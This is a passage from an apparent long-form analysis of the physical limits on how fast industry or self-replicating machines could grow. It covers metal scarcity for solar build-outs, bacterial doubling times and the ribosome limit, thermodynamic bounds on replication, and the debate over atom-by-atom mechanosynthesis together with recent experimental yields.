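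Finding the copper could also take too long. Many undiscovered deposits lie deep underground in remote places, and Meinert and colleagues thought explorers would probably find only about 1.1 billion tonnes by 2050. Robots could drill faster, but reserves took decades to grow in the past, and that record doesn't show they could grow as much in a year or two.

Skinner warned in *Earth resources* (1979) that once ordinary deposits ran out, scarce metals would have to be extracted from common rock, which would take a very large amount of energy. Before that point, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but weighs half as much.

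### Elements for a solar build-out

Binder calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need at four sizes. The smallest, 18 terawatts (TW), is close to the world's present energy use, and the largest would cover all land. The amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | Under 0.19 | No figure |
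| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | No figure |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | At least 2,000 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | At least 7,500,000 |

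Caesium reserves would run out at about 60 TW and iodine reserves at about 70 TW, both less than two doublings from present energy use. Tin and nickel reserves would last until about 500 TW, and copper reserves until 1,100 TW. By the figures in Binder's table, the 1.5 billion tonnes of known copper would be enough for only 1,700 TW. Copper would therefore last until panels covered most of the land, as he writes, only if builders could also find and mine the undiscovered deposits.

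Schnebele (2026), in *Iodine*, estimates that the sea holds about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, but at such a low concentration that extracting one tonne would require processing about 17 million tonnes of seawater. Some seaweeds concentrate iodine to up to 0.45% of their dry weight, and they were a major iodine source until 1959.

Caesium is harder to replace with a similar element. Rubidium can do many of the same jobs, but it is no easier to obtain (Tuck, 2026, *Cesium*). Binder expects that engineers could design the light-absorbing layers without caesium. Builders could also return to silicon panels, which need neither caesium nor iodine, but today's silicon panels take much longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

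The rate of mining would become a problem long before the deposits ran out. Expanding the system from 50 to 100 TW would require about 4.5 million tonnes of iodine. Producers outside the United States now supply about 34,000 tonnes a year, so that is more than 130 years of their output. If the system doubled every 16 days, they would have to supply iodine about 3,000 times as fast.

### The scarcest element in a small replicator

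Freitas applies a test similar to the extraction ratio in NASA's lunar factory to microscopic replicators. For each element, he divides its share of the machine by its share of living matter or the Earth's crust, whichever contains more of it. The largest ratio is the factor by which replication slows.

Freitas examined three diamond-based components that Drexler had designed: a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear. Sulphur makes up between 3.7% and 8% of their mass, but only about 0.2% of the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter. Replication would therefore take 19 to 41 times as long as it would with material containing the right mix of elements. Scarcity of fluorine could slow it by a factor of up to 26, nitrogen by up to 19 and phosphorus by up to 13.

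If replication took 41 times as long, a replication time of 100 seconds would become 68 minutes, and converting the biosphere would take about three and a half days instead of two hours by Freitas's formula for continuous growth. The shortage would also limit the total mass of the machines. Living things contain only enough sulphur for machines weighing 2.5% to 5% of the biosphere, compared with the 23% that Freitas assumes. This lower limit removes only the last two or three doublings, so the slower replication matters far more.

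The factor of 41 depends on the design. Freitas thinks a careful choice of composition could avoid most of the delay from nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine, and using less sulphur would shorten the delay from that element too. His rule also assumes that a machine spends all its time gathering material. If assembly takes longer than gathering, a shortage causes less delay.

Air is a much poorer source. By mass, the motion controller is 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, the four elements that Yudkowsky's imagined bacteria would take from the atmosphere. But air contains so little carbon that getting enough would require air weighing nearly 6,000 times as much as the controller. The controller is also 4% silicon, which is present in air only as dust, and collecting enough would require filtering air weighing about 80 million times as much as the controller.

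Freitas thinks a machine made almost entirely of the four common elements would be very difficult to build but is theoretically possible. He estimates that material and energy supplies would each limit such a machine to a replication time of at least about 10,000 seconds if it were a micrometre across, or 1,000 seconds if it were a tenth of that size. Smaller machines have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can collect what they need faster.

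Ocean plankton face the same kind of limit. All known life needs iron, which is the fourth most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but very little dissolved iron reaches the surface waters of the open ocean. This shortage limits plankton growth in many of those waters.

### Growth at the edge

When only the machines at the edge of a colony can reach fresh material, growth is no longer exponential. If the edge advances at a constant speed v, a flat colony covers an area of about

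π × (v × t)²

after time t, so its mass rises as the square of time. A colony that grows in every direction, like a ball, has a volume of about

(4/3) × π × (v × t)³

and its mass rises as the cube of time.

Suppose 1,000 machines, each about a metre across, can each make one copy a day when they have material. Their number doubles daily as long as all of them have it. But if they are packed into a disc or a ball, only the outermost layer can reach material, so the radius grows by about a metre a day.

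| Time | All machines have material | Disc, edge only | Ball, surface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 days | 1 million | 2,400 | 18,000 |
| 30 days | 1.1 trillion | 7,200 | 199,000 |
| 100 days | Over 10³³ | 44,000 | 5 million |

Machines that always had material would be numerous enough to cover the Earth's surface after 39 days. But machines spreading as a disc whose edge advanced a metre a day would take about 55,000 years to reach the far side of the globe, 20,000 km away.

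A colony that grows only at its edge takes longer to double each time. Once a disc is much larger than its seed, it needs about 41% of the time it has already been growing to double in area. A disc that has grown for 100 days needs another 41 days, and one that has grown for ten years needs about another four years. Faster machines help only by moving the edge outward faster.

### Wind and freight

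Replicators that can travel can start new colonies on fresh material, so their growth can stay close to exponential for longer. Their travel speed then limits how fast they can spread. Freitas assumes that tiny machines drifting through the air move at 10 metres per second, roughly the average wind speed. Starting from a single point, they would need at least 23 days to travel the 20,000 km to the opposite side of the Earth. His own formula gives about 26 days, which he rounds to 30.

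That bound is optimistic because winds do not carry everything outward in straight lines. Air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. But the bound applies only to growth from one place, and a population that is already widespread has less distance to cover.

Growth from one place would take 30 days, far longer than the two or three hours that Freitas's fastest replicators would need if they were already everywhere. Doubling faster than once every six to seven hours would therefore not shorten the total time.

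Heavy industry has to move far more material, and ships are slow. A bulk carrier covers roughly 600 km a day, so a 10,000 km voyage takes about 17 days. If the economy doubles every year, that delay raises the effective cost of the cargo by about 3%. If it doubles every 16 days, the cost more than doubles, and over half of everything ever shipped on that route is still at sea.

A fast-growing industry would have to build its furnaces close to its mines and start new centres wherever it found more ore. Using nearby ore would help only for a while. If ore is evenly spread, doubling the hauling distance puts four times as much within reach, which is enough for the industry to double in size only twice more.

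Aircraft would avoid the delay, but they use about 60 times as much energy as a bulk carrier to move the same load. Flying a kilogram of steel 10,000 km takes about five times the energy needed to make the steel. Flying only scarce ingredients would take much less energy. For example, a square metre of Binder's solar film contains about three grams of iodine, and flying that iodine the same distance would take about 5% of the energy needed to make the film.

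## How fast living things double, and why

Living things copy themselves from raw materials, the smallest in only minutes, but nobody has built a factory that can. Forecasts that industry will eventually double in days or weeks rely heavily on the example of living things. How well that example applies to machines depends on why some organisms double faster than others.

### Measured doubling times

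The fastest-growing bacterium on record is *Vibrio natriegens*, which biologists first isolated from salt-marsh mud in Georgia, USA. R. G. Eagon first described its doubling time of 9.8 minutes in 1962, according to *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759* (Maida, Bosi and colleagues, 2013). *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives 9.4 minutes.

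Such speeds depend on the food. According to *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*, the bacterium doubles in 15 minutes at 37 °C in brain heart infusion, a broth made from animal tissue, with three added salts. Adding sea salt instead cuts the time to 9.8 minutes. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that researchers have seen doubling times below ten minutes mainly in rich broths like this one, and only for short periods. *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, takes about 20 minutes in good conditions (*Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes*).

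| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Rich broth with sea salt, 37 °C | 9.8 minutes | 102 |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth, 37 °C | 20 minutes | 50 |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | Constant bright light, warmth, extra carbon dioxide | About 2 hours | 8 |
| Duckweed | Fertilised water, good light | 1.3 to 4.5 days | 0.15 to 0.5 |
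| Fruit flies | Warmth, unlimited food | 1 to 7 days | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Rats | Good conditions | 6 weeks | 0.017 |
| African elephants | Protected herds with plenty of food | 10 years | 0.0002 |

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live on sunlight, and microalgae are single-celled algae. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a doubling time of a couple of hours for the fastest of them. The figures for duckweed cover many kinds, and only the quicker ones double in under 48 hours, the time *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives for the whole family.

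The fruit-fly figures are the least certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that flies can double their biomass in less than a week, while a reader of Forethought's research note estimated one to three days. The flies' life cycle makes both plausible. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days, and a female can lay several hundred eggs. If 100 of each female's eggs survive, half of the survivors are female, and mothers are two weeks old on average when they lay, the population grows fiftyfold every two weeks, which means it doubles about every two and a half days.

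Elephants multiply slowly because a female usually bears one calf at a time, after a pregnancy of almost two years. Even the fastest-growing herds add only about 7% a year.

### The ribosome limit

A ribosome is the molecular machine that makes proteins, by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Cells need ribosomes to make all their proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,000 amino acids and can join roughly 20 a second, so making the protein for one more ribosome takes

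7,000 ÷ 20 = 350 seconds

or almost six minutes. The calculation is the same as for a factory made entirely of 3D printers.

If each ribosome had to make all the protein for another one in a single piece, their number would double every 350 seconds. In fact the protein comes in more than 50 small pieces, which many ribosomes make in parallel. For n pieces of equal size that take a total time τ, the growth rate is

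g = (n ÷ τ) × ln(1 + 1 ÷ n)

The doubling time is τ if the protein is made in one piece, and falls to 0.70 τ, or about four minutes, if it is made in 50. Smaller pieces shorten the doubling time because less of the ribosomes' work is in unfinished protein at any moment.

Shlomi Reuveni and colleagues showed mathematically in 2017 that dividing a ribosome's protein into many pieces of similar size speeds up ribosome production. They found that using RNA also speeds it up, because enzymes rather than ribosomes make the RNA. RNA is about two-thirds of a bacterial ribosome's mass. If that mass were protein too, the minimum doubling time would triple to about 12 minutes, longer than *V. natriegens* actually takes.

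Making ribosomal RNA can still limit how fast a cell doubles. Each ribosomal RNA gene can start roughly one RNA copy a second, so the seven sets in *E. coli* could supply only about 8,000 ribosomes in 20 minutes, while a fast-growing cell needs tens of thousands. *V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets, according to *Is faster always better?*. Both bacteria also gain extra copies of the genes by duplicating their DNA early.

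Bacteria that divide quickly have to start copying their DNA early because copying it is slow. The *E. coli* strain BL21 has about 4.6 million base pairs (the units of the genetic code). Two sets of enzymes start at the same point and work in opposite directions, each copying about 1,000 base pairs a second, so the whole job takes about 38 minutes. The cell can still divide every 20 minutes because it begins the next round of copying before the current one is complete. A factory could likewise overlap slow jobs, but it would have to keep more half-finished work on hand.

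The four-minute minimum applies to a cell whose ribosomes make only more ribosomes. Real cells also need enzymes to digest food, supply energy and build membranes. If ribosomal protein is a share φ of all the protein a cell makes, the doubling time is roughly four minutes ÷ φ.

| Share of effort spent on ribosomes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 8 minutes |
| 40% | 10 minutes |
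| 20% | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 40 minutes |

In rich broth, *E. coli* devotes about a fifth of its protein synthesis to making ribosomes, which is consistent with its 20-minute doubling time. *V. natriegens* would have to devote about two-fifths, unless its ribosomes work faster. *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Marine Bacterium Vibrio natriegens* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2013) notes that the bacterium's growth requires an extremely high rate of protein synthesis.

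In 2021, Nathan Belliveau and colleagues tested whether any process other than making ribosomes might limit how fast *E. coli* can grow. They compared measured amounts of its proteins at 36 growth rates with estimates of the amounts needed for each task, from taking in food to copying DNA. They concluded that none of the other tasks sets the maximum growth rate, and that making ribosomes imposes an unavoidable limit.

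*V. natriegens* therefore grows within a factor of about two and a half of the fastest rate such ribosomes would allow, even in a cell that made only ribosomal protein. Small changes seem unlikely to speed it up much. Researchers searched a collection of *V. natriegens* mutants, each with a disrupted stretch of DNA, and found none that grew faster. A much faster replicator would need a different kind of constructor, and whether molecular machines could provide one is disputed.

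### How much heat a copy must release

Thermodynamics sets a separate limit. A bacterium often turns food into a second bacterium, but nobody has ever seen a bacterium turn back into its food. Processes that are so much likelier to run forwards than backwards must increase entropy, a measure of disorder, and they usually do so by releasing heat. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, turned this into a formula for the least heat that a replicator must release:

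q ÷ kT + Δs ≥ ln(g ÷ δ)

Here q is the heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the food. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a new copy turns back into exactly its original ingredients at rate δ. Heat is measured in units of kT, the typical energy of random molecular motion, which is about 4.3×10⁻²¹ joules for a warm bacterium.

No one can measure δ for a bacterium, so England estimated an upper limit on the chance of reversal. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between amino acids in its proteins, and each takes around 600 years to break on its own in water. He argued that a cell is even less likely to turn back into food than to have all these bonds break within one 20-minute division. By this estimate, division must release at least about 42 kT of heat per bond.

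*E. coli* releases a measured 220 kT of heat per bond, less than six times the minimum. England's 2012 preprint put the ratio below three, but he later revised his estimate of how a growing cell might fall apart. The heat released per kilogram of product, which engineers call its dissipation, is about 5 MJ for dry bacteria, compared with a minimum of about 1 MJ.

A bacterium that gives off close to the minimum heat could still be far from its maximum speed. The growth rate appears inside a logarithm, so copying ten times as fast would add only 2.3 kT to the minimum heat for each copy if δ stayed the same. England wrote that, as far as the second law of thermodynamics is concerned, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster without giving off more heat. He expected the speed of particular reactions, such as those in ribosomes, to be a far tighter limit. The formula shows only that thermodynamics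 would not forbid faster bacteria, although MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* suggests that engineers might create them.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the formula does not limit growth even in principle. His first objection concerns populations of more than one. If every replicator has a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its ingredients, the minimum becomes ln(g ÷ δ) + ln n, where n is the population size. This minimum rises without limit as the population grows, but the heat released per copy is finite, so the two chances can't both be fixed.

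His second objection is that real replicators die by turning into waste, which is a different process from copying run backwards. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. If δ is that rate, the formula requires only 7.6 kT for a whole bacterium, less than the energy from one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. The actual figure is about 50 billion times higher.

Kolchinsky also found a problem with England's example of a self-copying RNA molecule. When enough of a by-product is present, the copying reaction can run backwards and remove a link in as little as a minute. England had assumed that this reverse reaction is slower than the breakdown of the molecule by water, which takes about four years per link.

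The objections rule out using a machine's breakdown rate to calculate how much heat it must release or how fast it could copy itself. They don't affect the second law, and England's comparison of a bacterium with its least likely reversal may still be roughly right. For bacteria, the two physicists agree that other limits apply long before the thermodynamic one.

### Why larger organisms are slower

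An organism twice as long, wide and tall as another has four times the surface but eight times the mass. If it takes in food through its surface, it needs twice as long to collect its own mass. The time to double would then rise with the cube root of mass. Animals do somewhat better because lungs, guts and blood vessels give them more surface inside. Their energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of mass, so the time they need to process their own mass in food rises roughly as the fourth root of mass.

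Freitas and Merkle suggested this rule for replicators in general. The table applies it to organisms, starting from fruit flies, which weigh one milligram each and double in number in two and a half days.

| Organism | Mass | Doubling time by the rule | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 1 trillionth of a gram | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Rat | 300 grams | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
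| African elephant | 5 tonnes | 1.8 years | 10 years |

The match is partly luck, since the fly's doubling time is uncertain and cyanobacteria of about the same size as *E. coli* take six times as long. Elephants double more slowly than the rule predicts because a calf has to grow for a decade or more before it can reproduce. Large organisms also need bones, trunks or stems to hold them up. Duckweed floats, so it needs little supporting tissue, and nearly all its cells collect light.

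Forethought cites the speed of small organisms as evidence that smaller objects are faster to build. By the rule above, a 20 kg replicator would double in about five and a half months, within the three to six months that Lackner and Wendt proposed for their desert robots. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory would take nearly four years to double, compared with the one year its designers chose.

A factory doesn't have to follow this rule, however. A solar farm is flat, so doubling its size also doubles its collecting area, and a large farm can collect as much sunlight per kilogram as a small one. But spreading out increases distances, which accounted for more of the energy in Binder's solar design than the panels did.

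### Why life on sunlight is slower than life on sugar

Plants turn at most a few per cent of sunlight into new growth. Sunny places average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, so at 3% efficiency a square metre of plants gains about 0.5 MJ a day. A thin mat of duckweed might contain 25 grams of dry matter per square metre, which holds roughly 0.5 MJ. The mat therefore takes about a day to store as much energy as it already contains. Because new growth also captures sunlight, the mat could double sooner than that, but not in less than about 16 hours, and the fastest duckweed takes twice that long.

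Plants with more mass per square metre take longer to double. A forest with 20 kg of dry wood and leaves per square metre would need over two years to capture the energy in its own mass, even if it spent none on staying alive. Single cells under a lamp can double much faster while they are few, because each gets bright light. Once they are crowded, they shade one another, and the culture can add only a fixed mass per day instead of doubling.

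Bacteria in broth have an easier task than cells that live on sunlight, because fuel reaches them from every side, day and night, and includes amino acids they can use directly. When *E. coli* gets only glucose and simple salts, it must make its own amino acids and takes about an hour to double. Cells that live on sunlight must also make the pigments that catch light and large amounts of a slow enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. Making the proteins for those jobs leaves them fewer resources for making ribosomes.

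### Whether industry could match these speeds

MacAskill and Moorhouse use organisms as a proof of concept that industry might eventually double in days or weeks. A fruit fly has a brain, a digestive system and limbs that handle objects, yet flies can double their biomass within a week. If people could build useful robots that copied themselves as quickly, all of industry might expand at a similar rate, though MacAskill and Moorhouse are not confident it would.

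They also give two reasons why industry might grow faster than nature. First, natural selection doesn't favor changes that slow growth now but would speed it up later, while people can plan for later growth by spending years building a chip plant. Second, competitors, predators, disease and fuel shortages limit populations in the wild, but they think an automated economy would largely escape these problems.

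The argument about foresight is sound, but the ribosome calculation suggests that evolution has left the fastest bacteria little room to double faster. Planning would help more where organisms are far from any known limit, as elephants are. A planned system of specialised factories would also lose time waiting for deliveries from one factory to another, a delay that a bacterium avoids by carrying all its equipment with it.

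Wild populations grow far more slowly than those in laboratories. In 2018, Beth Gibson and colleagues estimated how often bacteria divide in nature by comparing the number of mutations that build up in a year with the number that arise in each generation. They estimated that *E. coli* takes about 15 hours to divide, 45 times as long as in rich broth. Cells in a stable population also die as often as they divide, so the population does not grow even at that rate.

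Predators and disease account for some of this difference, and machines might face neither. Food shortages also account for some of it, and industry can run short of energy and materials too. We can't tell from the biology of a well-fed fly how quickly industry could expand its supply of them.

Bacteria growing in broth also have low closure, because other organisms make the ingredients. Cattle and the plants they ate took months or years to produce those in brain heart infusion. Other laboratory broths use protein from milk, of which the world's dairy animals produce around 30 million tonnes a year. Starting from one dry tonne, bacteria that doubled every 9.8 minutes and turned all their food into new cells would use up a year's production in about four hours. After that, they could grow only as fast as the dairy industry supplied more protein.

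Duckweed is a fairer comparison for a self-sufficient industry, since it needs only sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It is a complete replicator weighing about a milligram, and it can double in a day or two. However, its fastest measured growth was in water that people had already fertilised.

Binder accepts that biology proves copying can be much faster than his solar design achieves. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he objects that fast-growing microbes and algae cannot generate electricity, hold large structures together or move energy over long distances, all of which an economy needs. He concludes that "nothing algae-like could power a real economy". Trees do build large, durable structures, but they take years.

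This is a strong objection to using the doubling time of algae to forecast how fast steelworks and power lines could double, but it is weaker for an economy that doesn't need them. Binder says that if machines could do all their work where they collect their energy, energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days. Organisms already do this, but so far most of them produce nothing in quantity except more organisms.

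A reader of Forethought's note proposed getting around the problem by breeding small creatures that multiply quickly, such as fruit flies, and then having them merge and change into large biological robots. The robots would build ordinary mines and factories. A caterpillar's change into a butterfly shows that living tissue can be rebuilt into a very different body, but no known animal forms by merging thousands of others. The reader hoped that fusion power would let the population grow to outweigh billions of people. However, another industry would first have to use that power to make food for the flies, and they could keep doubling only as fast as that industry did.

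## Whether machines built atom by atom could replicate faster

A ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, which limits even the fastest bacteria to a doubling time of at least several minutes. Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing, or building objects by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Its central step is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine makes a chemical bond by pushing reactive molecules into place. He argued that machines made of stiff materials such as diamond could place molecules tens of thousands of times faster than a ribosome does.

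### Why small machines work quickly

Drexler set out the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). Part of it is that smaller machines can handle their own mass faster. If the tip of an arm moves at the same speed whatever the arm's size, an arm one-tenth as long finishes each movement in a tenth of the time and has a thousandth of the mass. If each movement places one atom, the smaller arm can place its own mass in atoms in one ten-thousandth of the time. So a machine that builds atom by atom has to be extremely small to copy itself in a reasonable time.

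Drexler's arm contains about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip moves at 1 cm per second and has to travel only 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) for each placement, which takes a millionth of a second. The arm could therefore make a million placements a second.

Some reactions are fast enough for this. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, converts carbon dioxide to bicarbonate about a million times a second. But the enzyme repeats one easy reaction on whatever molecules drift in, and the arm would have to carry the right molecule to the right place every time.

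A single arm placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Drexler therefore designed a factory with enormous numbers of machines working in parallel. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, small organic molecules would enter in solution, and a mechanism would sort and orient them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would then join them into progressively larger parts. The factory would produce an object of about 1 kg, roughly 20 cm across, in about an hour.

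If ten stages of assembly turn molecules one nanometre across into a 20 cm object, each stage must make parts that are, on average, about seven times as long as those from the stage before. Each part then consists of roughly 300 smaller ones. Larger machines take longer to make each movement but have far fewer pieces to join, and the final stage would have to fit only one piece about every 12 seconds.

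Placing a kilogram of carbon atoms in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms. According to Freitas and Merkle, each arm and its supports contain about 10 million atoms, so all the arms together would weigh less than 3 grams. The factory's copying speed would depend mostly on how much other machinery the arms needed for sorting, carrying and cooling. According to Freitas, Drexler estimated that such a system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. The hourly doubling that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* also relies on Drexler's designs.

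### From one arm to a complete replicator

A machine's replication time is roughly its mass divided by its rate of output, as for the lunar factories. The table gives this estimate for several designs, with mass and output counted in atoms, assuming that each placement adds one atom.

| Design | Atoms | Atoms placed per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm alone | 4 million | 1 million | 4 seconds |
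| The arm with its supports | 10 million | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| Freitas's assembler, with two arms | 70 million | 2 million | 35 seconds |
| Merkle and Freitas's assembler, if one arm does the work | 204 million | 1 million | 204 seconds |
| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 seconds |

Freitas's assembler has two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer. It would weigh about as much as the smallest cells that can live on their own. Freitas gives a replication time of about 100 seconds instead of 35, which allows the arms almost three operations for each atom. That is sensible, because a tool has to pick up its cargo, deliver it and get ready for the next placement.

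Smaller arms would barely shorten this time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a later manipulator, designed atom by atom, needed only 2,596 atoms instead of millions. But Drexler's two arms account for 8 million of the assembler's 70 million atoms, so shrinking them to almost nothing would save only about 11%.

Faster arms would help more. Freitas thinks a one-second replication time is out of reach. It would require the arm tips to move at about 100 cm per second. If drag rises in proportion to speed, each placement would take 100 times as much energy, and the arm would give off 10,000 times as much heat per second.

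Heat makes the machine less reliable because hot atoms shake more. In an example from Freitas, a 10-nanometre sensor measuring a force of 10 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27 °C, 3% at 227 °C and 16% at 727 °C. An assembler that relied on one such reading per atom would make 140,000 mistakes in each copy at 27 °C and 11 million at 727 °C. Repeating the measurements would catch most of the mistakes but would use up the time that faster arms had saved. Heat would also damage the machine more often.

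### Heat released per kilogram

Drexler estimated that ordinary designs would release about 100 MJ of heat per kilogram of carbon-rich product. That is about 2×10⁻¹⁸ joules per atom, slightly more than the energy of the strongest carbon bonds. For comparison, Freitas calculates that the world's plants take in about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix. He expects early nanomachines to be little more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has refined for billions of years.

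Drexler also calculated that dissipation could in theory fall to about 0.1 MJ/kg. The next table shows how much heat a kilogram of replicators would give off at each level.

| Time to make its own mass | At 100 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1,000 kW | 1 kW |
| 1,000 seconds | 100 kW | 0.1 kW |
| 1 hour | 28 kW | 0.03 kW |

A single microscopic machine in water would lose its heat easily. But if building each kilogram of new machines released 100 MJ of heat, a kilogram of them packed together and copying themselves every 100 seconds would boil away about 0.4 litres of water a second. With the same heat per kilogram, heat would also limit the growth of a worldwide population of replicators long before the speed of their arms did.

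Reaching the lower figure would require nearly every step to be reversible. In an ordinary reaction, two molecules bond and the energy released escapes as heat. A reversible machine would instead lower each atom gently into position and use the pull of the forming bond to drive its next movement, as a descending lift car can help raise another.

But 0.1 MJ/kg is only about 2×10⁻²¹ joules per atom, or half the energy of random molecular motion (kT). An isolated step that releases so little energy runs backwards about 60% as often as it runs forwards. The machine would have to link many placements to one shared drive that kept them all moving forwards, and Freitas knew of no design that could do this. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler and Merkle later calculated that a reversible computing system would release 10,000 times less heat per operation than *Nanosystems* had estimated. But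 their analysis was less cautious than the one in *Nanosystems*, and a computer doesn't have to make new chemical bonds.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these proposals was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine would need many fingers to control a reaction, because it would have to steer the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was placing. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

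Drexler replied in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that his designs had no such fingers. A tool would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen spot, and ordinary chemical forces would make it react there, as they do in enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley objected that enzymes need water and that many materials can't be made in it. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and use no enzymes. Smalley still doubted that simply pushing two molecules together could make them react precisely.

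Computer simulations gave the sticky-finger objection some support. titotal describes a study of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool held the pair between two germanium atoms, each part of a diamond-like cage. The pair bonded easily to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, it failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time.

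In later, more detailed simulations by the same research programme, the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The first study also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips touched, and that one tool could pull hydrogen off another. A factory with huge numbers of these tools would have to keep them apart.

The programme's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work in 2008. After ten months it had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Researchers have to return a probe tip damaged by diamond to a metal sample to repair it, but on silicon they can usually restore the tip on the spot. The team switched to silicon and used a tip to flip atoms mechanically between two positions. When titotal reviewed the field in 2023, nobody in the programme had placed carbon on diamond.

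### Carbon atoms placed on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has since placed carbon atoms on silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The inverted version moves a flat silicon chip over molecules standing upright on another piece of silicon. Each molecule serves as the microscope's tip and carries atoms to the chip.

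Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to place carbon pairs on a hydrogen-coated chip at 4 K, close to absolute zero. One transfer goes as follows:

1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive sites.
2. A higher voltage strips a protective iodine atom from the tool and exposes its carbon pair.
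3. The researchers align the tool with the two sites and switch the voltage off.
4. They push the chip towards the tool and pull it back, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper each time, until an image shows that the carbon has moved.
5. They move to a fresh tool for the next pair.

After placing one pair, they could attach a second to it to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The table gives the yields for a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

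| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These results answer both of Smalley's finger objections for this reaction, because one tool was enough and it usually released the carbon. The tool worked by pushing and pulling in a straight line, which Smalley had doubted could control a reaction. The researchers also built a pattern of nine pairs, and isolated pairs stayed intact for days to weeks.

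Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, showed how much a tool's performance depends on its design. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then swapped the germanium atom holding the carbon for another carbon atom, which grips more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L-shaped pattern.

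Even a perfect record over 163 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of almost 2%. A replicator would need far greater reliability. Freitas's assembler would take 35 million transfers if each delivered two atoms. An even chance of building it without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 50 million. The best yield in the table corresponds to about one error in 37.

The machine could also tolerate some faults or correct them. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards correction when they removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier operation had left behind. But correcting mistakes takes time, and the machine first has to find them.

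### Shaking, shifting surfaces and vacuum

The physicist Richard Jones raised different objections in *Soft Machines* (2004) and later articles. Molecules at room temperature shake constantly and stick to one another. Cells use both effects, and their parts find one another by random motion and bend as they work. Jones argued that engineers should copy cells instead of shrinking the rigid gears and arms of ordinary factories.

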